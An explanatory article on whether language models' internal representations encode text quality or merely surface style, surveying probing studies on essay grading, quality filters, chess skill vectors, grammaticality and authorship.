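# What internal representations in language models encode about text quality versus surface style

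## What text quality, surface style and internal representation mean

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. It computes these probabilities through dozens of stages of arithmetic, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every position in the text. Researchers call these lists internal representations because the numbers vary with properties of the text such as its language, topic and tone.

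Language models now grade essays, pick the better of two chatbot answers and select web pages for training further models. If a model's internal numbers vary with how good a text is, people could use them to check those judgments. But good texts also tend to be longer, tidier and more formal than bad ones, so in most collections of text, numbers that tracked only those traits would look much like numbers that tracked quality.

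Style here means how a text expresses its content. Surface features are the parts of style that a program can count without understanding the text, such as words, commas, bullet points and bold type. Irony is also part of style, but a program can't detect it with simple counts.

### From text to hidden state

Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest, and the reply is "About 70 °C, because the air pressure is lower." Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. At this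 point "lower" has the same vector in the reply about Everest as it would in a sentence about prices.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention block compares a token with the tokens before it and brings in a weighted mixture of their information; a feedforward block then processes each token's vector by itself. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe how both blocks add their output to the vector they received instead of replacing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the rule for a whole layer as

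hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where hₗ is the vector after layer l and Fₗ is everything the layer computes. The final vector is therefore the original one plus the contributions of all the layers, and something that an early layer writes can persist to the end. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

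Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "About" can therefore draw on the question but not on the later words of the reply, though it may reflect a prediction of what comes next. The hidden state at the closing full stop can draw on the question and the entire reply, which is why many researchers measure hidden states at the last token. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) does this with Chameleon-7B, an image-and-text model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers each.

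### Reading a score from a hidden state

No one can look at 4,096 numbers and see a grade in them. The usual instrument is a linear probe. A researcher freezes the model, runs a collection of labelled texts through it, records one hidden state h per text, and fits a formula that predicts the label:

s = w·h + b

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight from w, sums the products and adds a constant b to get a score s. If the label is a grade, s is the predicted grade, and if the label is yes or no, another function converts s into a probability. The researcher then tests the probe on texts that were not used to fit it.

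A second reply to the Everest question looks better than the first but is wrong. It has a heading, "Boiling Point at High Altitude", the figure **100 °C** in bold, and two bullet points saying that water boils at the same temperature everywhere.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for correctness and one for formatting, each 1 or 0. In the Everest pair, the plain, true reply is (1, 0) and the formatted, false reply is (0, 1). Suppose also that the training texts came from careful people who checked their facts and formatted their work, and from careless people who did neither, so that the two numbers always match. Probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) would then all give the same score to any given training text, and all three would be perfect on new texts from the same collection. On the Everest pair, however, the first would score the true reply higher, the second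 would score the false reply higher, and the third would score them equally. Even if a model's hidden states didn't encode correctness at all, a probe could still be perfect on that collection by using formatting.

Formatting is a confound in this example, meaning a feature that varies with quality in the data, so a probe can use it in place of quality. Fitting procedures do little to prevent this. Many penalize large weights, and when two numbers carry the same information, the penalty makes the probe rely more on the one that varies more, which may well be the formatting. Researchers mainly address the problem by comparing the probe with a surface baseline, a predictor that receives only the countable features, or by subtracting what those features predict (residualization).

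### What the studies mean by quality

Those remedies still assume that the label is correct, but the label is someone's judgment of a particular aspect of a text. Grammatical correctness is the narrowest such aspect. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) describes *ELLIPSE*, a collection of graded essays with separate scores for grammar, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, conventions and cohesion. Two raters drawn at random from a pool of 26 scored each essay, according to *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026). Even when raters score each aspect separately, one aspect can influence the score for another. In an older experiment, trainee teachers told to grade content alone still let spelling and punctuation errors affect their grades.

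That experiment comes from the literature review in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), which also shows why proficiency and an examiner's grade need to be kept apart. Proficiency is how well a writer commands the language, which Fleckenstein and colleagues estimated from English marks, reading and listening tests and the students' own view of their writing. A grade applies to a single essay. In this study, professional examiners graded 2,389 essays by secondary students in Germany and Switzerland for organization, development of ideas and accuracy of language. Proficiency and background variables accounted for 38 percent of the variation in grades, and adding the word count raised this to 62 percent.

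Bias is the obvious explanation, but an argument takes space to develop, and a student who writes more in thirty minutes may be showing a real skill that the proficiency tests missed. Fleckenstein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 84 trainee teachers rated essays chosen so that length and official grade were unrelated. The trainees rated short essays higher, at an average of 3.11 compared with 2.70 for long ones, and penalized long essays of low quality most. The experiment can't show who was biased, because it used the examiners' grades as the standard. If examiners give too much credit for length, trainees who judge fairly will seem to penalize it. Fleckenstein and colleagues side with the examiners because of their training.

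Much of the research on automatic grading uses *ASAP*, a set of American school essays from a 2012 competition. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reproduces *ASAP* instructions for raters to grade on their overall impression from a single reading and ignore errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation. The grades still correlate with essay length at about 0.70, according to *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025). The way the official grade is calculated also varies by essay topic. For some topics it is the sum of two raters' scores, and for others it is the higher or lower of the two.

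Factual correctness seems safer because the label comes from an answer key or a fact-checker, so bullet points don't affect it. It gives the right result on the Everest pair. But some questions are easier than others, so a predictor can still use question difficulty as a shortcut. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used hidden states to predict whether small models would answer correctly. This improved on the best predictor built from the prompt and its difficulty category by about 3 percentage points or less, which is within the noise.

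Most chatbot rankings are based on reader preference. In Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, users see two anonymous answers side by side and vote for one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 127,000 of these votes with formatting, length and language in a single statistical model. An answer's odds of winning rose by 11 percent for each standard deviation increase in bold type, 8 percent for length and 17 percent for variety of vocabulary. These associations don't establish that style caused the wins, because a longer answer may also be more complete. Adjusting the ranking for presentation moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more, but the new ranking was no better a guide to capability on outside benchmarks.

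Prize juries, critics and, more recently, language models judge literary merit. *What is Good?* (2026) first extracted a model's stated criteria from its written reasoning, which amounted to craft, depth and voice, and then damaged texts one feature at a time to measure the effect on the model's scores. Damaging sentence structure lowered the scores most. Simplifying the vocabulary hardly lowered them, although the model's reasoning often praised precise word choice. A probe trained on such scores therefore learns to track the features that affect them, which may differ from the stated criteria.

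### The GPT-3 quality filter

The best-known case of a misleading quality label comes from the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. To filter junk out of a large crawl of the web, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of the crawl. OpenAI treated resemblance to the first group as quality, without anyone grading the pages. The classifier has the same form as a linear probe, but its inputs are counts of words and word sequences instead of a hidden state.

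In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, articles twice as long scored 9 percentage points higher, and those that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. Schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas scored higher. Each of these area effects was modest, and all the school variables together explained only 14 percent of the differences in score between schools.

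The filter also failed to match other standards of quality:

| Outside standard | Result |
|---|---|
| News sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable or unreliable | No detectable difference in filter scores |
| Examiners' grades on 12,100 English-proficiency essays | Correlation of 0.12; the essay topic predicted the filter score far better |
| Pulitzer Prize winners | Poetry and plays scored below fiction and nonfiction, and below amateur fan fiction |

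This is evidence about labels, but only weak evidence about hidden states, because a count of word sequences cannot check facts. Later filters rely on something closer to judgment. A language model rates sample pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and developers train a smaller network to imitate the ratings. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and scored both versions with three such filters. The average score rose on all three, from 1.19 to 1.49 on the most stable one. Part of the rise may be deserved, since a rewritten page may be easier to learn from. But when people applied the same criteria to the 100 pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, their ratings averaged 0.77 points below the language model's,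 which suggests that the inflation starts with the labels.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that this kind of filtering still reliably improves models trained on the remaining pages, mostly because it removes the worst ones.

### Four hypotheses

Several accounts of what a language model's hidden states contain would fit a successful quality probe.

1. Models hold a quality variable distinct from style. Somewhere in the hidden state is a direction along which the plain, true Everest reply lies above the polished, false one, and the same direction ranks essays and news reports sensibly.
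2. Models hold only a bundle of style cues. A probe for quality then adds up formality, length, fluency and the like, and the polished falsehood wins. The cues need not be crude. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) found axes such as formality and sarcasm in a model's activations, where the same analysis of a separate text encoder's output picked up mainly length and shared vocabulary.
3. Models hold an estimate of what kind of writer or source produced the text. The hidden state would encode something like "encyclopedia" or "hurried student", and a quality probe would work because some sources are better than others. The GPT-3 filter behaves in this way by construction.
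4. There are several qualities and no single one. Correctness, grammar and literary merit each have their own representation, and a probe for one is of little use for another.

The source hypothesis is hard to distinguish from the style hypothesis because most of a model's evidence about who is writing comes from style. The two predict different results when the apparent author changes but the style stays fixed, for instance when only the byline is changed. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a more direct test, a procedure that searches English descriptions of hidden states for statements about the text's author. To distinguish a single quality variable from several separate ones, one can test whether a probe trained on essay grades also ranks factual answers correctly, which it should do only if the two kinds of quality share a direction. A model could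 also represent a mixture of these things, and a large one could represent them all.

### Decodability, influence and use

Even if a probe detects quality itself, it doesn't show whether or how the model uses that information. This question arises most often for judges, language models that compare or score texts and state a verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) separate three claims in *Opening LLM Judges*. Decodability means that someone can predict the label from the hidden state. Causal influence means that editing the hidden state changes the verdict. Causal use means that the judge relied on the information to reach its verdict, without any edit to its hidden state.

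Decodability is the weakest sense of internal representation, because a model may not use information that can be decoded from it. Suppose a model chooses between two options and always gives the first a score of 5. It gives the second a 1 when the first is right and a 2 when the second is right. The model always picks the first option, yet anyone could tell the correct answer from the second score. These numbers are invented, but *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample of this form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in its review of probing that hidden states can also carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

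Experiments have found that probes can read information a model doesn't use, and that models can use information probes recover poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used patching, which replaces a hidden state with the one from another run, to study image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the objects' tokens, but patching those tokens had no effect. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer, though probes recovered little. High probe accuracy also doesn't reliably show which layer matters most. In Chameleon-7B, the probe for one property did well across layers 0 to 15, while intervention had its largest effect at layer 5.

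Influence does not establish use, because an edit can push a hidden state somewhere that ordinary text never takes it. A changed verdict then shows only that later layers respond to the edit. Removing information tests use more directly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier method, amnesic probing, which deletes the information a probe reads and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. With that method, the probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how much task performance fell after the deletion. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim decodability and influence for their judges but leave open whether the judges use the information.

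### How the studies keep score

Accuracy is the share of cases a probe or judge gets right. It can only be interpreted relative to chance, which is 0.5 for a choice between two equally likely answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that judges scored 0.456 on a test whose worse answers look better. This is below chance, so the judges erred systematically rather than guessing. To check their probe, they also trained it on shuffled labels, and its accuracy fell to 0.507.

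AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a correct answer, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing again gives 0.5. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), surface features of partly written answers predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.515, and adding hidden states raised it by 0.243.

Essay grades call for something else, because a 4 in place of a 5 is a smaller mistake than a 1. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between two sets of grades beyond what chance would produce and penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, give the formula

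κ = 1 − (Σ WᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ WᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with Wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (n − 1)²

where O counts how often one rater gave i and the other j, E is the count expected by chance, and n is the number of possible grades. On a six-point scale a miss by one point costs 0.04 and a miss by five points costs 1. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

On *ASAP 2.0*, a newer essay collection, human raters agree with each other at a kappa of 0.745, and the six models that Ormerod and Kehat trained agree with the official grades at 0.784 to 0.798. The higher figures don't mean that the models judge essays better than the raters do, because the models learned to match the official grades. If the people who set those grades share a preference for long essays, matching that preference also raises kappa.

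## Why a next-word predictor might represent quality: theory and first tests

A language model's main training only adjusts it to assign a higher probability to the token that actually came next, and uses no quality ratings. Its hidden states will therefore contain information about quality only if that information helps with prediction or comes along with something that does.

Representing quality could help a model predict the next word because writers are fairly consistent. A page with three spelling mistakes in its first paragraph will probably have more in its second, and a model that detects this pattern will predict the second paragraph better.

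### Inferring the writer

Let z be the kind of person who wrote a text. Then

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | context, z) · p(z | context), summed over all z

where the vertical bar means "given". For each kind of writer, the formula takes the probability that such a writer would continue with a particular word, weights it by how probable that kind of writer is given the text so far, and adds up the results.

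Suppose half of all texts come from careful writers, who make a mistake in 5 percent of their sentences, and half from careless writers, who make one in 30 percent. Before reading anything, a predictor should assign a 17.5 percent chance of a mistake to the first sentence. A careful writer produces three clean sentences in a row with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, and a careless writer does so with probability 0.70³ = 0.343. After three clean sentences, the probability that the writer is careful is 0.857 / (0.857 + 0.343) = 0.71, and the chance of a mistake in the next sentence falls to about 12 percent. If that sentence contains a mistake, the probability that the writer is careful drops to 0.29, and the chance of a mistake in the following sentence rises to about 23 percent. A predictor that updates its estimate this way will predict mistakes better than one that always uses 17.5 percent.

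Formatting is also evidence about the writer. Suppose half of careful writers use headings and bullet points but only a fifth of careless writers do, and that formatting and mistakes are otherwise unrelated. Formatting alone then raises the probability that the writer is careful from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71, as much as three clean sentences did. A model that stores only this probability has no record of whether it came from accuracy or from bullet points. If this argument is right, the model should have a variable that mixes skill and style.

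How badly the mixture misleads depends on which mistakes the model can detect. If each reply to the Everest question counts as one sentence, the same invented numbers give these probabilities of a careful writer:

| Reply | Model can detect the factual error | Model cannot detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and true | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Formatted and false | 0.29 | 0.71 |

A model that has learned how air pressure affects boiling would rank the two replies correctly, despite the formatting. Otherwise it could rank them only by their formatting, and would put the worse reply first.

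The formula holds for any way of sorting writers into kinds, and a network could predict well without computing p(z | context) anywhere, so the formula alone does not show what hidden states represent. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network does compute p(z | context).

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, ran a small experiment with an invented encyclopedia. Each article consisted of ten statements by a single author, who believed one set of propositions, a different set, or both sets even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 articles without author labels. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the kind of author in 98 percent of new articles. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state of articles by the first kind of author, it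 produced that author's propositions 89 percent of the time.

Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on real text, in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single number in the network's hidden state distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92 percent accuracy, and setting that number by hand controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network generated. The number tracked the reviewer's opinion of the product, though, not the quality of the review. Andreas adds that language models infer authors less cleanly from ordinary text than from the toy encyclopedia, as their contradictions within a single document show.

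Unlike the encyclopedia's authors, who differed only in what they believed, real authors also differ in how they write. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) treats each training text as the work of an agent whose settings fix both beliefs and style. The agent "BBC", for example, believes that COVID vaccines are safe and writes formally. Truthful agents may resemble each other enough for a model to learn a "truthful persona". The hypothesis leaves open whether that persona represents truth or only the superficial features of truthful text.

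### Player skill in a chess model

Chess offers a cleaner test than prose because players have Elo ratings, which estimate skill from game results. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict the next character without being given the rules or the players' ratings. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), still made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time.

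Karvonen then trained a linear probe on hidden states from the middle of the game to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5 percent of the time. A probe on the same network with random, untrained weights reached 69.3 percent, because even an untrained network passes on a scrambled version of the moves. This second probe is a partial surface baseline, and training added 21 percentage points to it. Leaving out the players in between made the task easier, since most games in the collection fall between 1550 and 1900. When Karvonen had a probe predict the rating itself, it missed by 150 rating points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network.

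To test whether the model's play depends on this information, Karvonen averaged the hidden states from 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding the resulting "skill vector" to the hidden states should make the model play better, and subtracting it should make it play worse. The opponent was Stockfish, a chess program, at its weakest setting, and each condition had 5,000 games:

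| Start of the game | Win rate, unedited | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The losses alone are weak evidence. Karvonen used only edits that left more than 98 percent of moves legal, but almost any disturbance can make a player worse. The gain on the scrambled boards is much harder to get by accident. Karvonen's explanation is that 20 random moves look like the work of bad players, so the model continued as bad players would. The skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 such games as low-skill. In terms of the formula, the model could produce better moves but assigned too low a probability to a strong player having made the earlier ones.

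The latent-source argument predicts this behaviour, which shows how estimating the source can differ from estimating quality. The random moves gave no information about which next move was best, yet they lowered the standard of the model's play.

Because Karvonen measured the effect in wins, the skill vector must carry something that affects playing strength, though it may also carry style of play. The experiment is an early one on very small models, and writing quality can't be measured by counting wins over 5,000 games. The closest equivalent to an Elo rating for a writer is a proficiency grade, which depends on human judgment.

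### Why likelihood is not quality

A simpler idea needs no probe. Because a language model learns from human writing, the probability it assigns to a text (the text's likelihood) may already measure how good the text is.

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth et al., 2020) tested this with GPT-2. The model continued the openings of news articles, and 146 crowdworkers rated 100 continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The paper compared these ratings with each continuation's log probability, a negative number that is closer to zero for more likely text. Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58 and then fell. For a continuation of 30 tokens, the length in the main experiments, −58 corresponds to an average probability of about 14 percent per token.

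One of their examples begins with a report on the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. A reasonable continuation about the team's players had a log probability of −74, while one that soon began repeating the opening word for word was far more likely, at −14. Each copied word is easy to predict, but the repetition makes a poor article. Very unlikely continuations were nonsense.

This failure is rare unless someone looks for highly probable text. Fewer than 0.5 percent of GPT-2's ordinary samples were above the turning point. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of continuations with equal likelihood, and raters still preferred the ones GPT-2 wrote with a setting that favours likely words at each step. So quality can vary while likelihood stays the same. The raters often disagreed (kappa of 0.20), so the estimated position of the turning point is unreliable.

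Zhang and colleagues attribute the general mismatch to how models learn. Training penalizes a model heavily for assigning low probability to sentences people wrote, but less for assigning some probability to bad sentences no one wrote. Good sentences therefore tend to get high likelihood, but bad ones can too.

Even for grammar alone, likelihood mixes several things together. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, express the probability of a sentence s in the same way as the latent-source formula, with different hidden variables:

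P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over m and g

Here m is the message the writer wants to convey, and g is 1 if the writer expresses it grammatically and 0 otherwise. A grammatical sentence with an unusual message can be less likely than an ungrammatical sentence with a common one. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely mention more than one moon.

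The remedy is to compare minimal pairs, which are sentences with nearly the same message, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The probability of the message, P(m), then affects both sentences about equally, so the difference between their probabilities mostly reflects grammar. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in about 80 percent of pairs. When they pooled all the sentences and used likelihood to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones, the AUC never exceeded 0.75, even after they corrected for length and word frequency.

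### A probe for grammar

The hidden states that produce a model's likelihoods could represent grammar and message separately, even if the likelihoods mix the two. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for this separation.

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and Project Gutenberg, a library of older books, and made a damaged copy of each sentence where possible. They inserted one to five random words into a third of the copies, as in "She bursts into tears fringe and walks away", removed one to five words from another third, and shuffled a stretch of five words in the rest. They labeled the originals grammatical and the copies ungrammatical. Some labels were wrong, since damage can leave a sentence odd but grammatical. When they had Claude Opus 4.6 check 5,000 damaged sentences, it judged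 about 6 percent acceptable.

Wang and colleagues ran the sentences through six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, none of them tuned to follow instructions, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the last token. They chose the layer using held-out sentences from the same collection, and the middle layers generally worked best. The main test used sentences from other datasets, whose grammaticality labels did not come from automatically corrupting sentences. *BLiMP* contains 67,000 minimal pairs, while *CoLA* and *SyntaxGym* provide sentences that they scored one at a time. For comparison, they also scored every sentence by its log probability divided by its number of tokens.

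They also applied the English probe to six other languages without further training. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy is measured on minimal pairs, and AUC on all the sentences pooled.

| Test | Measure | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, *BLiMP* | Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 |
| English, *BLiMP* | AUC | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
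| English, *CoLA* | AUC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| English, *SyntaxGym* | AUC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Swedish | AUC | 0.64–0.66 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Dutch | Accuracy | 0.84–0.85 | 0.76–0.77 |
| Dutch | AUC | 0.61–0.63 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Italian | AUC | 0.60–0.63 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Russian | AUC | 0.45–0.47 | 0.56–0.58 |
| Japanese | AUC | 0.57–0.61 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Chinese | Accuracy | 0.65–0.66 | 0.68–0.69 |
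| Chinese | AUC | 0.56–0.57 | 0.60 |

The probe's advantage over likelihood is clearest on pooled sentences, where differences in message reduce likelihood's accuracy most. When the message is fixed, as in minimal pairs, likelihood can be the better guide to grammar. It was more accurate than the probe on Dutch minimal pairs in all four models that Wang and colleagues tested in languages other than English, and on some English pairs. For ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in, likelihood was correct on 82 to 89 percent of pairs across the six models, and the probe on 71 to 78 percent.

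Wang and colleagues didn't compare the probe with a surface baseline, although the artificial damage leaves surface traces. Deletion shortens a sentence, and random insertion adds out-of-place words. These traces would be little help with the two sentences about cats, which have the same number of words and differ only in the last one, so the probe's success on *BLiMP* makes a simple shortcut unlikely. In the reverse test, a probe trained on *BLiMP* detected the artificially damaged sentences with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98.

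Next they tested whether the probe had learned to detect oddness in general rather than just bad grammar. They used pairs of grammatical sentences in which one describes a less plausible event, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Likelihood was substantially better than the probe at picking the more plausible sentence. This is a good result for the probe, because a measure of grammar should be poor at judging plausibility.

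The two scores also ranked sentences quite differently. Depending on the model and test collection, the rank correlation between probe score and log probability ranged from 0.09 to 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probe isn't merely measuring likelihood. However, the correlation doesn't show that the model stores grammaticality and likelihood separately. The hidden states contain a good deal of information about both. A different probe predicted log probability from last-token hidden states fairly well, explaining 51 to 68 percent of its variation, and adding log probability as an input to the grammar probe didn't consistently improve it.

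### A harder test of likelihood

A correlation does not rule out that the probe uses likelihood as one of several clues. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested this by making likelihood misleading during training. They took their grammatical examples from the least probable fifth of sentences and their ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on likelihood would learn to treat improbable sentences as grammatical.

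The probe was the average hidden state of grammatical sentences minus the average of ungrammatical ones, with no further fitting. Across 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, the misleading training examples reduced average accuracy by at most 3.19 percentage points. Successful probes in the five strongest models averaged only about 67 percent accuracy in English, so a three-point drop removes a noticeable part of their lead over guessing but leaves most of it.

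Li and Kim also checked for overlap with other properties that make sentences more or less acceptable, including plausibility, factual truth and how easily a reader can picture the scene. Grammar probes carried over to about 11 percent of these other tests, compared with 56 percent of tests on other kinds of grammatical error. The probe worked almost as well after Li and Kim subtracted from the grammar direction the part it shared with these other properties, but it did no better than chance after they subtracted the average direction for other grammatical errors. This suggests that different grammatical errors share a direction that isn't simply a general one for "good sentence".

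The results depend heavily on the model. A probe trained on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook succeeded on 13 percent of the *BLiMP* categories in the smallest model and 94 percent in the largest. On minimal pairs, likelihood beat the probe by up to 13 points in small models, but the probe sometimes beat likelihood by up to 7 points in larger ones. Transfer from English to other languages lowered success rates slightly in two Llama models and sharply in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

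### From grammar to other kinds of quality

Together, the two studies make a good case that many language models encode grammaticality in a form that neither likelihood nor plausibility fully explains. Neither study edited the models' hidden states, so the evidence shows only that grammaticality can be decoded from them. A model's answers may also leave out information that its hidden states contain. When Wang and colleagues gave their models a few examples and asked directly whether sentences were grammatical, the answers were less accurate than the probe on every dataset.

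It's also unclear why prediction produces such a direction. Li and Kim mention other researchers' proposal about truth, which is that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones, so tracking which kind a text contains improves prediction. Grammatical errors may cluster in the same way, as they do for the careless writers in the worked example. Li and Kim didn't test this, but others could, because the training texts of some of their models are public. Another possibility is that models learn the distinction from language lessons and linguistics papers, which explicitly mark sentences as right or wrong.

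If errors do cluster by writer, the latent-source argument should extend to other skills that stay fairly constant through a text, such as checking facts or organizing an argument. These skills are harder to test than grammar. Wang and colleagues could produce tens of thousands of examples automatically because shuffling five words nearly always breaks a sentence's grammar, whatever its register. No equally simple edit makes an argument weaker or a story duller without also changing the style.

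A grammar probe also can't measure the other kinds of quality. It might well score the false reply about Everest above the true one, because the false reply contains complete, grammatical sentences and the true one, "About 70 °C, because the air pressure is lower", is a fragment.

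## Probing studies of style, authorship and genre

A probe trained to predict text quality can base its score on any stylistic information in a hidden state, even if the model also represents quality. Probes trained to predict style show how much of that information is available.

### Formality, complexity and figurative language

*Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2023) finds directions for formality, complexity and figurativeness using only seven pairs of phrases for each. The pairs include "my dad" and "father" for formality, "help" and "assist" for complexity, and "fall" and "plummet" for figurativeness. For each trait, the method subtracts the vector for the first phrase in each pair from the vector for the second and averages the seven differences. To score a new text, it measures how closely each token's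 vector points in that direction and takes the average.

The test was to pick the more formal, complex or figurative of two texts with similar meanings. The models were encoders, meaning transformers in which each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The surface baseline treated rarer words as more formal, complex and figurative.

| Pairs | Word frequency | Best single layer | Position of that layer |
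|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, words and phrases | 83.2% | 86.2% | 4 of 24 |
| Complexity, sentences | 51.0% | 76.5% | 1 of 12 |
| Formality, words and phrases | 61.0% | 68.7% | 1 of 12 |
| Formality, sentences | 41.4% | 82.4% | 12 of 24 |
| Figurativeness, sentences | 49.7% | 72.9% | 14 of 24 |

For isolated words, rarity accounts for most of the encoders' success on complexity. Static word vectors, which involve no layers, also did about as well as the encoders on complexity and better on formality. On sentences, word frequency did not help and the encoders still did well, so their vectors must encode more about style than word rarity.

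*Sampling Reveals Style* found style directions without example pairs by sampling many completions of one prompt and identifying the directions along which their hidden states varied most. The method worked on two Qwen models and Llama-3.2-3B, but on DeepSeek-7B-Chat its precision against human annotations fell to 35.3 percent, because the directions of greatest variation mainly reflected text structure.

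### Recognizing novels and their authors

In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) cut novels into excerpts of up to 128 tokens, which could start or end mid-sentence. They ran the excerpts through Llama-3.2-1B, a small 16-layer model, and trained probes on the last token's hidden state. For long excerpts, a linear probe on deep layers distinguished George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* more than 90 percent of the time.

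Every test excerpt came from a novel that the probe had already seen parts of, so it could have used characters' names or the subject instead of style. To check, Sarfati and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify 13 books. It was right 75 percent of the time, and its mistakes were concentrated among books by the same author:

| Author | Confusion between the author's own books | Confusion with other authors' books |
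|---|---|---|
| Hawthorne | 45.6% | 3.3% |
| Woolf | 44.8% | 2.1% |
| Austen | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Twain | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Melville | 6.6% | 2.1% |

This is good evidence of style, but subject probably matters too. Austen's three novels are all about courtship among the English gentry. Melville's two books are *Moby Dick*, about whaling, and *Pierre*, a domestic drama. The probe seldom confused them.

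To control for topic, Sarfati and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write fiction in a nineteenth-century style on the same six topics, such as sailing and marriage. Linear probes could still distinguish the two models' texts. Topic can't explain this result, but each model may have reused certain names and plots, which could also distinguish the texts.

When Sarfati and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in each excerpt, a probe still distinguished Eliot from Woolf with 97 percent accuracy, which suggests that it relied on vocabulary. But a probe trained to separate Flaubert from Hugo in French worked about equally well on English translations, with around 80 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 63 to 65 percent on pairs that included Zola. French vocabulary doesn't survive translation, so the Flaubert–Hugo probe must have used features that translation preserves, such as subject, names or manner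 of narration.

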